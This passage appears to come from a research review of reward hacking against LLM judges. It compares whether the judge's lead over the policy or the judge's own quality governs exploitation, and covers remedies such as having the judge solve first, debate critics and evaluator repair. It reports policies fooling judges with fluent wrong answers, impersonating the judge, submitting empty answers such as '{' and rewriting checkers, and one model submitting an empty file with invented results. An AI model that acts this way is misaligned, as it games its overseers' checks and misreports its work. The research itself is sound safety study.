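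On the factual questions, the judge accepted fewer answers than were right. With full reasoning, the number accepted was close to the number right, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The two numbers can therefore be close because the policy makes few mistakes, even if the judge misses many of them.

### Making the judge answer first

The judge could solve 93% of the problems but accepted most of the policy's wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a value one has already seen. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) recounts the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People who saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations at 25%, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%.

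The judge accepted wrong answers even though its standard instructions told it to solve each problem independently. A stricter version, which told it to recompute the answer and reject the policy's if in doubt, still left a false-positive rate of 71.9%. Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before making any comparison, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. This test used 128 problems, so 1.2% represents about one accepted wrong answer. When the judge solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the policy's answers, the rate was also about 1%.

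If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. The rate should usually be lower, since two models that are both wrong will often give different answers.

Solve accuracy also shows how much ability the judge left unused. Out of 100 wrong answers, the judge with the stricter instructions accepted about 72. It would fail to solve only about seven of the 100 problems, so at least 65 of its mistakes were on problems it could solve. The policy was exploiting a weakness in how the judge checked answers, as with the pathologists, rather than a gap in mathematical ability, even a local one.

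Anchoring may not be the only cause. Zhou's standard instructions listed the score before the explanation, so a judge that followed this order gave its verdict before writing out any reasoning. In the experiment with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems first could write 2,048. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more room to reason, rather than from committing to an answer.

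The method also prevented exploitation when Zhou used it as a training reward. Zhou rewarded only answers that matched the judge's own blind solution, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The training hardly changed the policy's accuracy at mathematics.

### What the remedy requires of the judge

Having a judge commit to its own answer first helps only if the judge can find the right one. On programming problems, committing first made an 8-billion-parameter judge more reliable but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. This supports part of the gap view, since a judge's ability determines how much protection it can offer once it has to use that ability. It also means that committing first helps least on problems that are too hard for the judge. Overseers most need help with those problems,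 since they could simply use the answers of a judge that already solves 93% of the problems.

The remedy also depends on the judge comparing its own solution with the policy's reply. If Zhao and colleagues are correct, very large judges solved the problem but compared their solution with the reference instead, so their ability to solve it made them easier to fool.

A judge's answer may not be independent even if the judge writes it before comparing outputs. For the hard prompts on Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 was instructed to answer the request itself before comparing the two models. In the screenshot example, it wrote its own answer first but had already read the policy's output, so it followed the made-up requirements and produced almost the same program. The method worked better for Zhou's problems, where the answer is a single number and a program can check whether two numbers match. Zhou leaves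 essays and other open-ended work to future research.

### Wrong answers that other judges also accept

A different judge might catch what the first one missed. Zhou gave the Qwen3-4B policy's answers to several judges that were not used in its training. The table comes from one of the three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
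| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring three judges to agree helped only a little, because they tended to accept the same mistakes. All three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, when about 497 would be expected if their verdicts were independent. Zhou shows that if every judge favours plausible answers, no voting rule can correct that bias unless an extra vote for an answer can count against it. When Zhou used the agreement of all three judges as the training reward, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of that reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

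A much more capable judge may still be harder to fool. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to imitate conversation, using a 3-billion-parameter judge. The models learned to write at great length, repeat earlier turns and offer several replies at once. These tricks all worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, although the paper gives no figures. The results with GPT-4.1 show that a large lead in ability does not guarantee that a judge will be harder to fool.

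### Selection without training, and with full reasoning

Zhou's main experiment used elementary mathematics and a policy that was not allowed to reason at length, so it may exaggerate what would happen in ordinary use. Another experiment, on programming problems, had neither limit. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned in full and wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then judged its own programs. Hidden tests showed which programs worked.

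With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the test pass rate. When Zhou chose the program the judge rated highest out of 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. This was best-of-n selection, so the model was not trained to get the judge's approval.

Exploitation therefore does not require suppressed reasoning. Like the main experiment, the programming test had low accuracy, which left the judge many wrong answers to choose from. Difficult problems alone are not enough. On the two hardest levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B reasoned in full and was right 63.7% of the time, and before any training the judge's acceptance rate was only 8.6 points too high. Zhou did not train a policy on either the programming or the mathematics task, so these results show the effect of selecting among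 answers a model already gives, but not whether training would make its mistakes more convincing.

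## Whether the gap or the judge sets the speed and depth of exploitation

A policy can exploit a judge more capable than itself, but the speed and depth of exploitation vary widely. This variation may depend on the judge's lead over the policy (the gap account) or on the judge's own quality (the judge account). Under the gap account, overseers need a better judge every time the policy improves, while under the judge account a good judge should stay useful for longer.

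### Why the two accounts are hard to separate

Suppose researchers train a policy against a weak judge, then train a fresh copy against a strong one, and exploitation takes longer the second time. Both accounts predict this, because the second judge is stronger and the gap between it and the policy is also larger.

A simple formula shows what would distinguish them. Let J be the judge's ability and P the policy's, both in log-odds, and let t be the number of training steps before exploitation sets in:

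log t = a + bJ + cP

On both accounts, b should be positive, meaning that better judges take longer to exploit. On the gap account, only the difference J − P matters, so c equals −b and an improvement in the policy cancels an equal improvement in the judge. On the judge account, c is zero. An experiment with a single policy can estimate b but not c. To estimate both, researchers need a *crossed* design, which pairs several policies with several judges so that some pairings have similar gaps but different judges.

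### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang ran a crossed experiment with two Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on worked solutions, the policies solved 33% and 61% of held-out school mathematics problems, respectively. Wang then trained both policies with four judges, only the smaller policy with three more, and only the larger policy with Qwen3-0.6B, the only judge smaller than its policy.

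Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the right answer, and had to answer immediately whether the solution was correct. The reward rose with the probability the judge assigned to "Yes" rather than "No". Training lasted 150 to 250 steps, with two to four runs per pairing.

Before training, Wang set an acceptance threshold for each pairing so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers. If the judge's false-positive rate at that threshold starts at FP₀ and later reaches FP, the *fooled fraction* is:

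h = (FP − FP₀) / (1 − FP₀)

For example, the 0.5B policy raised the 7B Qwen judge's false-positive rate from 16% to 47%, so h was 0.31/0.84, or about 0.37. Depth is the average of h over steps 101 to 150. Onset is the first step at which h reaches 0.5 in two successive five-step windows. Wang also reports onset at a threshold of 0.3. The gap is again the judge's lead over the policy in log-odds.

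| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Gap | Steps to h = 0.3 | Steps to h = 0.5 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.76 | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.29 | 17 | 21 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.40 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.99 | 23 | 37 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.75 | 49 | 192 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.49 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |
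| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.87 | 19 | 39 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.39 | 34 | 46 | 0.80 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 2.38 | 23 | 44 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 1.86 | 13 | 19 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 2.29 | 17 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.41 | 18 | 30 | 0.98 |

The figure of 192 steps is a statistical estimate, because three of the four runs in that pairing ended before h reached 0.5.

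The policies gained approval without getting better at mathematics. Average accuracy on the held-out problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any pairing. The 3B Qwen judge accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers before training and 91% after 150 steps, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Under the 1B OLMo judge, accuracy fell to 2%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller policy showed no clear gain. The smaller policy might therefore have failed to improve in so few steps under any reward.

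The accepted wrong answers were fluent attempts at the problem. For example, the 7B Qwen judge approved a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. In a sample of 220 such answers, the first mistake was most often a wrong plan (127 answers), followed by an arithmetic slip (54). Slips were about as common under the 7B Qwen judge as under the 1.5B one, so the policies do not seem to have exploited weak judges by finding sums the judges could not check.

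### Depth followed the judge

The policies exploited better judges less deeply. Across the twelve pairings, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and the depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14), where −1 would mean that better judges always ranked lower for depth. The correlation between depth and the gap was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. But size did not predict depth across families. Against the smaller policy, the depth of exploitation was 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 for the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

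Wang chose two comparisons of speed before running the 3B Qwen judge. In the first, the 0.5B policy with the 3B judge had a gap of 2.40, and the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge had a gap of 1.49. In the pairing with the wider gap, h reached 0.5 after 26 steps rather than 90, about 3.5 times sooner, whereas the gap account predicts that exploitation should take at least as long when the judge is further ahead. In the second comparison, the pairing with the wider gap was also exploited sooner, by a factor of 1.9.

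The figure of 3.5 probably exaggerates the difference. The 7B judge's depth settled just below 0.5, so small fluctuations determined when a run crossed that threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the first pairing was 2.6 times faster.

These comparisons count against explaining exploitation by the gap alone, but the judges' AUCs don't explain the difference well either. The 3B and 7B judges had similar AUCs, 0.844 and 0.873. Llama 8B had almost the same AUC as the 3B judge and resisted exploitation only slightly longer. Something that AUC does not measure made the 7B Qwen judge unusually hard to fool.

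The four judges that trained both policies allow a more direct check on c, because the judge stays the same while the policy's ability changes. If the gap sets the pace, the more capable 1.5B policy should fool each judge sooner. It took longer with three of the four judges, at both the 0.3 and 0.5 thresholds. With the 7B Qwen judge, it reached 0.5 sooner but reached 0.3 at about the same time. Most of these differences are small or uncertain. The 1.5B policy may have taken longer because it started with more right answers, so training could raise its approval by making those answers more common. That would fit the coding studies in which more capable models cheated less, but Wang did not test this explanation.

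### How much twelve pairings can settle

With only two policies, the gap and the judge's AUC are nearly the same variable. Each gap is the log-odds of an AUC minus one of two constants, so only the contrast between the 0.5B and 1.5B policies can separate the two explanations. The correlation with AUC differed from the correlation with the gap by −0.38 for depth (interval −0.95 to 0.00) and by 0.36 for speed (interval 0.00 to 0.91). Wang concludes that twelve pairings cannot formally separate the explanations for either outcome. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat pairings that share a judge or a policy as independent.

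The pairing with the smaller judge does little to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge. With Qwen3-0.6B as the judge, h reached 0.3 after 18 steps, compared with 17 for the 1.5B Qwen judge on the same policy, so the smaller judge was not exploited faster. Depth was already 0.97 with the larger judge, so it could not reveal a gap effect. Qwen3-0.6B also belonged to a different generation of models, used a different prompt format and solved the problems almost as well as the policy. It had about the same AUC as the 3B Llama judge but was exploited much sooner, which is another sign that AUC does not rank judges reliably across families.

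Wang also tried to predict the results for three new judges before training against them. AUC predicted the right order, but a random guess would be right one time in six. A more elaborate predictor, which had looked better on earlier judges, got one of the three comparisons wrong.

The paper is a recent preprint with one human author, Wang, who designed the study and reports checking the numbers and reading every sampled answer. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and wrote the manuscript. The paper records the plan for each stage before its runs and lists departures from those plans, which makes the work easier to audit. But at least one error seems to have survived the checks. The paper says that Gao and colleagues noted a conflict between their policy-size result and other internal findings, but their footnote about the conflict is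 attached to a different result, about how much data reward models need.

### A policy that overtakes its judge

Proponents of the gap account worry most about a policy that is clearly more capable than its judge, and none of Wang's policies was. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied that case with much larger models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training on a model judge's scores. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and less capable model. The task was competition mathematics. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own, and the policy started slightly below that but soon passed it.

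In ordinary training, the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. Before the decline, the judge had therefore trained a policy to solve more problems than the judge could. The policy learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its answers did this 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

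Kenton and colleagues then added a debating critic. The same model first solved the problem and then wrote a short critique of the solution. The judge read both before deciding, and the model earned reward as critic when the judge rejected the solution.

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a debating critic | 74.7% |
| Reward for right answers | 77.3% |

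The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge's approval and training on correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because an overseer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training. The benefit depended on capping critiques at 150 words. In early experiments without a cap, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. The comparison rests on three runs without the critic and four with it, and the researchers warn that their statistical confidence in the higher peak is overstated.

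Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and exploitation became faster. Both accounts predict this, because the change made the judge worse and, with the policy unchanged, increased the policy's lead over it. The experiment included no judge that stayed more capable than the policy, so it does not test the paper's claim that exploitation worsens when the judge is the weaker of the two.

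When the policy could rebut the critique, training with the weakened judge produced a policy almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge and a single critique. An overseer can therefore slow exploitation by changing what the judge reads, without replacing the judge. This result is still compatible with the gap account, because the critic was as capable as the policy and may have added to the judge's ability. That explanation doesn't apply to a preliminary experiment with no critic, in which exploitation became faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. The policy and judge were the same models in both setups, so a difference in their abilities cannot explain the change in speed.

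### Better judges and larger policies in other studies

Gao and colleagues had already varied both the evaluator and the policy in 2022. With reinforcement learning, they found that true quality followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The first term represents the initial improvement and the second the damage from exploitation. As they made the reward model larger, they could hold α constant while β fell smoothly. For illustration, if α is 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises true quality at the peak from about 1.4 to 1.8. A better evaluator therefore lets training go further before it does harm.

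The 1.2B and 6B policies overoptimised about equally, which puts c near zero and favours the judge account. The larger policy gained less from training only because it started from a higher level. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons were equally hard to exploit, whether their accuracy came from more parameters or more data. If so, the evaluator's accuracy matters more than its size. However, two policies are too few to establish a trend, and the models were from the GPT-3 generation.

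More recent evidence on policy size is mixed. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judges of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters that compared pairs of stories. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes provided the measure of true quality. ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, rejected an earlier version, according to Wang.

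When the judges gave verdicts without reasoning, a 4B-parameter policy's peak quality rating was 1,488 with a 4B judge, 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge. The rating kept rising as the judge grew beyond the policy's size. Because only the judge changed, a larger judge also meant a larger gap between judge and policy, so this result again fits both accounts.

Raychev and colleagues also held the judge at 4 billion parameters and varied the policy's size. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training, after about 460 steps, while the 4B policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8B policy at around step 130. The gap account predicts this pattern, and these results are the best evidence for it among these studies. But when the judge answered without reasoning, the 8B policy kept improving until about step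 450. The effect of policy size therefore seemed to depend on whether the judge reasoned, which neither account in its simple form allows. The researchers did not average over repeated runs, so chance could explain some of the difference.

Judge quality is also hard to define, because a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can be a poor guide to how it performs on the answers a policy learns to produce. On stories written by people, the study's reasoning judges agreed with the 32B model more often than non-reasoning judges of the same size did. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the non-reasoning judge reached the higher peak. One reasoning judge, saved partway through its training at 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version at 82.3%. Wang cites similar work by Huang and colleagues, in which policies still exploited more accurate mathematics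 checkers, especially those that had received extra training.

The 32B model may also have been exploited. In one of the settings where a judge without reasoning did better, 94% of the trained policy's stories began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different large model compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge, it preferred stories from the policy trained with the judge without reasoning in only 42 of 80 cases.

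### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would include policies clearly more capable than their judges and policies clearly less capable. Four models of different sizes from one family, each serving as both policy and judge, would form 16 pairings. The judge would be larger than the policy in six, smaller in six and the same size in four. Repeating the experiment with a second family would help separate the effect of size from peculiarities of the first.

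Varying only the judge's size would not separate its skill at solving problems from its skill at checking answers, because larger judges tend to be better at both. Researchers could separate these skills by using each judge in two ways, once asking for an ordinary verdict and once telling it to solve the problem first. Zhou's results suggest that solving first can greatly reduce false positives without changing the judge's ability to solve problems. Researchers could vary the policy's ability at a fixed size by first training copies of one policy on correct answers for different lengths of time.

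Before the main training, researchers would record three numbers for each pairing: the policy's solve accuracy, the judge's solve accuracy and the judge's false-positive rate on that policy's wrong answers. Wang measured solve accuracy for only two judges. With F as the log-odds of the false-positive rate, the earlier formula becomes:

log t = a + bJ + cP + eF

J now stands for the judge's solve accuracy, so that F can represent its skill at checking. The main views make different predictions:

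| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The gap sets the pace | b is positive and c is about equal to −b, even with F in the formula |
| The judge sets the pace | c is near zero, and some combination of J and F explains the results |
| Local weakness sets the pace | e is clearly negative, while b and c are near zero |

The same analysis could use depth instead of time, with the signs reversed. Several pairings should have policies and judges of nearly equal ability, because exploitation might change abruptly when the policy overtakes the judge, which a linear model would miss. The false-positive rate at the start may miss weaknesses that the policy reaches only later, so researchers should measure it again on a fresh sample of answers during training.

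The problems should be hard enough to leave room for improvement, and a comparison run that rewards right answers should confirm that each policy can learn in the time available. Mathematics may be unusually easy to judge, so at least one task should have no single right answer, and people should check the outputs.

This would not take much compute with small models. Each of Wang's later pairings, with four runs of the 0.5B policy, took 2.5 to 4.4 hours on one A100 processor. Sixteen pairings, two ways of judging and two families make 64 conditions, or roughly 160 to 280 processor-hours at that rate. Larger policies and harder problems would multiply that total, but even ten times as much would be less than half of the roughly 7,700 processor-hours that Liu and colleagues used for one of their long training runs.

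## What a limited system must be able to do to find a weakness

Training can reinforce only what a policy sometimes produces, so a policy that learns to exploit its evaluator without being more capable than it must still be able to produce the exploit occasionally.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine two rates that researchers can measure before training: how often the policy already produces a pattern and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying them by the number of responses in a training step gives the pattern's *exposure*, the number of rewarded responses it should earn per step at the start. With 256 responses a step, two patterns might compare as follows:

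| Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that advanced methods confirm the answer | 2% | 0.61 | 3.1 |
| Claims that theorems prove the answer, without a proof | 1% | 0.90 | 2.3 |

The judge accepts the second pattern more readily, but the first earns more rewards early on, so training should amplify it first. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues put both patterns into a policy's training data in these proportions. The policy then produced the first pattern in about 2.1% of its responses and the second in 0.4% to 0.6%, which gave exposures of about 3.3 and 0.9 to 1.35, respectively. In both runs, it exploited the first pattern before the second.

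### Predicting the first exploit

The policy in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, worked on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one. Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone "{" and the words "Thought process:".

In a step they call *seeding*, the researchers first took 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replaced some with empty ones, and fine-tuned the policy on the resulting set. Each pattern of empty answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every share. How often the policy produced a pattern therefore did not depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

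The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps against seven judges, and three runs used no seeding. Exploitation counted as started when the share of wrong but accepted answers with a given pattern rose by at least five percentage points in two successive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six and was the most frequent in only two.

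Exposure was only slightly better than the false-positive rate alone at predicting whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, an exploited pattern had higher exposure than an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 93.7% of the time.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers and its size both poorly predicted whether the policy would exploit it. The policy exploited one specialised judge in all three of its runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate model from which that judge was built in only one. It never exploited the smallest judge, which had a third as many parameters as the policy and accepted each empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems, but it did exploit a judge with 7 billion parameters. Another judge, with 35 billion parameters, had a narrow weakness, accepting "{" on 84.7% of problems but almost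 none of the other patterns.

Exploitation began roughly twice as soon when exposure was twice as high. In the main runs, a pattern had accumulated 234 to 804 rewarded responses by the time exploitation began, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 led to exploitation.

Exposure does not predict which pattern eventually dominates. In one of the two runs with the patterns in the table, the second pattern began to spread 20 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Once an exploit appears in most outputs, only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can begin to replace it. In the other run, the policy had stopped producing the second pattern, so the first one remained.

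All 12 runs with exploitation started from three fine-tuned versions of one small policy, and about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were empty answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more experiments with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and recorded their predictions beforehand. Exposure identified the first exploit in all six. In four other runs, they used a rule to block one pattern. Exposure identified the pattern that the policy exploited instead in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate identified it in none. Blocking the previously exploited pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another.

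### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues trained on two sets of problems. The original policy had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. All the exploitation occurred on the hard set.

The training algorithm explains much of this. It compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other seven answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted one receives an *advantage* of

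√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

and training reinforces the answer in proportion. An empty answer that is the only one accepted has an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge also accepts four of the others, the advantage falls to about 0.7. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems.

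On easy problems, an exploit may earn less reward than an honest attempt. If the judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time and the policy's usual answers 64% of the time, training will tend to make the pattern rarer. On hard problems, the judge accepts the same pattern far more often than the average answer. But the easy and hard sets came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

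This fits the coding studies in which more capable models cheated less, since a weaker policy finds more problems hard.

### Without seeding, no exploitation followed

The small policy almost never produced these exploits on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 original responses matched any of the 14 patterns, or about one every 36 steps at 256 responses a step. Even if a judge accepted all of them, their combined exposure would be below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern exploited first in the main runs. In the three unseeded runs, the policy did not exploit the judge within 300 steps, even though the judge readily accepted several of the patterns. It did so in all three matching runs with seeding.

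This result supports the gap view as much as the predictions support its rivals. The judge had obvious faults, but it was safe to train against because the policy did not try the answers that would exploit them. A more capable policy that could reason about what the judge rewards might submit an empty answer deliberately, even if its training data contained none. However, any language model can write "{", so the small policy had the ability but lacked the habit or a reason to try it.

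Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, found a similar obstacle with a different evaluator. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target. A program checked the result, but the models could rewrite both the puzzle and the program. Only two of eight models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which involved cheating. After further reinforcement learning, two models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters cheated more than 96% of the time. Smaller models were more resistant, although several with 3 billion parameters cheated often when 10% or 20% of the examples involved cheating. The weaker models copied an exploit that a stronger model had found, which supports the idea that finding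 an exploit takes more ability than using one. But one of the two models that cheated without any examples had only 3 billion parameters, and it did so by changing the target to match a sum it could do.

Small policies can also exploit a judge without anyone seeding the exploit. Lyu and colleagues' judges had the right answers and caught almost all ordinary mistakes, so the policy could fool them only with something unusual. Wang's judges did not have the right answers, and the policies exploited them with fluent wrong solutions, which small models routinely produce. Wang's smaller policy was wrong about 67% of the time, and the 7B Qwen judge initially accepted 16% of its wrong answers. That is about 27 wrongly accepted answers in 256, roughly a thousand times the exposure of the unseeded patterns. This comparison overstates the difference because it treats all wrong answers as one pattern,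 but it shows how much exposure depends on where a judge's weakness lies. Zhao and colleagues do not report any seeding either, and their 7B policy collapsed into "Thought process:", one of the patterns that the 1.5B policy almost never wrote.

### Patterns that are hard to produce

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied exploits that differed in how difficult they were to write. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring open-ended answers. They trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a 27-billion-parameter judge, adding a bonus whenever a second copy of the judge found a chosen feature. They tested four features on general instructions and health questions. They also asked the model, before this training, to produce each feature and measured how often it succeeded.

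| Rewarded feature | Success when asked | Exploitation began, general instructions | Exploitation began, health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 100% | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Polite phrases | 98.7% | Not observed | Step 68 |
| Praise of its own answer | 95% | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Set format | 66% | Step 301 | Not observed |

In five of the six settings with exploitation, the rewarded feature spread rapidly, rising by at least 40% in the 100 steps after exploitation began. The exception was a rigid three-part format. Its share of outputs took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, and more than tripling the bonus hardly changed this. The researchers conclude that the policy's limited ability to produce the format slowed its spread. This is plausible, but it rests on a single feature in one setting.

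Ability does not explain when the policy began to exploit each bonus. It could easily praise its own answers, yet it began to exploit the bonus for self-praise later than the one for format. Early in training, self-praise was more common in answers that scored badly on the rubric, so rewards for good work discouraged it. Features that often appeared in good answers spread sooner. The researchers suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare in their settings for the policy to discover in time. That would fit the idea that a policy must encounter a feature often enough to learn to exploit it, but they did not test this by seeding the two features.

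### The DeepSeek comparison

Reinforcement learning may also make a model more likely to try exploits in general. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks such as cleaning data and searching server logs. The models could run programs and read files, and some found shortcuts, such as a file of precomputed answers. DeepSeek-V3 took a shortcut 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). Both started from the same base model with 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone.

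The two models' success rates were much closer, at 77.8% for V3 and 81.2% for R1-Zero, so a large gain in ability at the tasks does not explain the difference in how often they used exploits. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and took no shortcuts on the standard tasks. OpenAI's o3 did almost as well but took shortcuts 11.8% of the time. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available, every model took shortcuts more often, with the rate rising to 22.3% for R1-Zero and 1.2% for Opus 4.5.

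Thaman calls the DeepSeek comparison observational because the models share a base model but differ in all their later training, so it cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. V3's reported rates for each kind of task, from 0.4% to 0.8%, are also hard to reconcile with the described sample. Ten examples with six steps each give 60 results per kind of task, so even one exploit would produce a rate of 1.7%. The benchmark also cannot compare a model's ability with a judge's, because scripts graded the work.

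Some of these exploits required the model to understand its evaluator, which let it find a weakness without relying on chance. In one case, R1-Zero read the code that would check its submission, worked out that the code asked for a trained model but never opened it, and submitted an empty file along with invented results.

### The minimum

A policy can exploit a judge without understanding it if it produces responses that the judge wrongly accepts, and does so often enough for training to reinforce them. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a pattern had to appear in at least 0.75% of responses if the judge always accepted it, or 1.5% if the judge accepted it half the time. This requirement is much weaker than the conjectured capability threshold above which agents undermine the evaluation itself.

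Longer training might lower the minimum further, but nobody has tested this. In the main runs, the smallest number of rewarded responses that preceded exploitation was 234. The unseeded policy gives one empty answer in 9,200 responses, so it would need about 2.2 million responses, or about 8,400 steps, to produce 234 empty answers. This estimate assumes that the judge accepts every one and that the rest of training does not erase such a rare behavior between occurrences.

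A policy is much less likely to find a complicated exploit by chance. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and the policy has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It will complete the exploit about once in a million attempts, or once in roughly 4,000 training steps. With a 90% chance at each step, it would succeed in about 12% of attempts. The policy's ability therefore matters most for exploits that earn no reward from the judge until they are complete.

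## Whether exploitation without a gap lasts, and whether it can do serious harm

Most of the judges in these experiments stayed the same throughout training, but a real overseer can change an evaluator once she sees it failing. So even if a policy can exploit an evaluator without being more capable than it, the overseer might stop the exploitation before it does much damage.

### The repair argument

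One argument holds that exploitation without a capability gap occurs but does not last long. Goodhart's law describes what happens when people optimise a fixed measure. If an overseer instead keeps adjusting the measure in response to what goes wrong, an exploit should last only until she notices it. An overseer who is more capable than the policy should notice soon and know what to change.

In the earlier worked example, the evaluator accepted a pattern twice as often as everything else, and the pattern grew from 1% of outputs to 24% in five rounds. A reviewer who reads 20 outputs at the start has an 18% chance of seeing the pattern. After three rounds her chance is 79%, and after five it is above 99%. Exploits become easier to find as they spread, which supports the repair argument. But if she waits ten rounds to look, the pattern will already make up 91% of outputs.

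If the evaluator starts accepting the pattern 45% of the time, the same rate as other outputs, the pattern stops spreading but keeps the share it has reached. To shrink that share, she has to accept the pattern less often than other outputs. If she accepts it half as often, the share takes as many rounds to shrink as it took to grow.

Another pattern may then take its place, so exploitation can continue even if no single exploit lasts. Suppose each review eliminates one pattern completely, and a new one immediately starts at 1% of outputs. Exploits then make up about 10% of outputs on average with a review every five rounds, and about 39% with a review every ten.

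Repairing an evaluator works only if its errors become visible, someone looks for them, the overseer wants to fix them, and fixes arrive faster than new exploits.

### Repairing reward models during training

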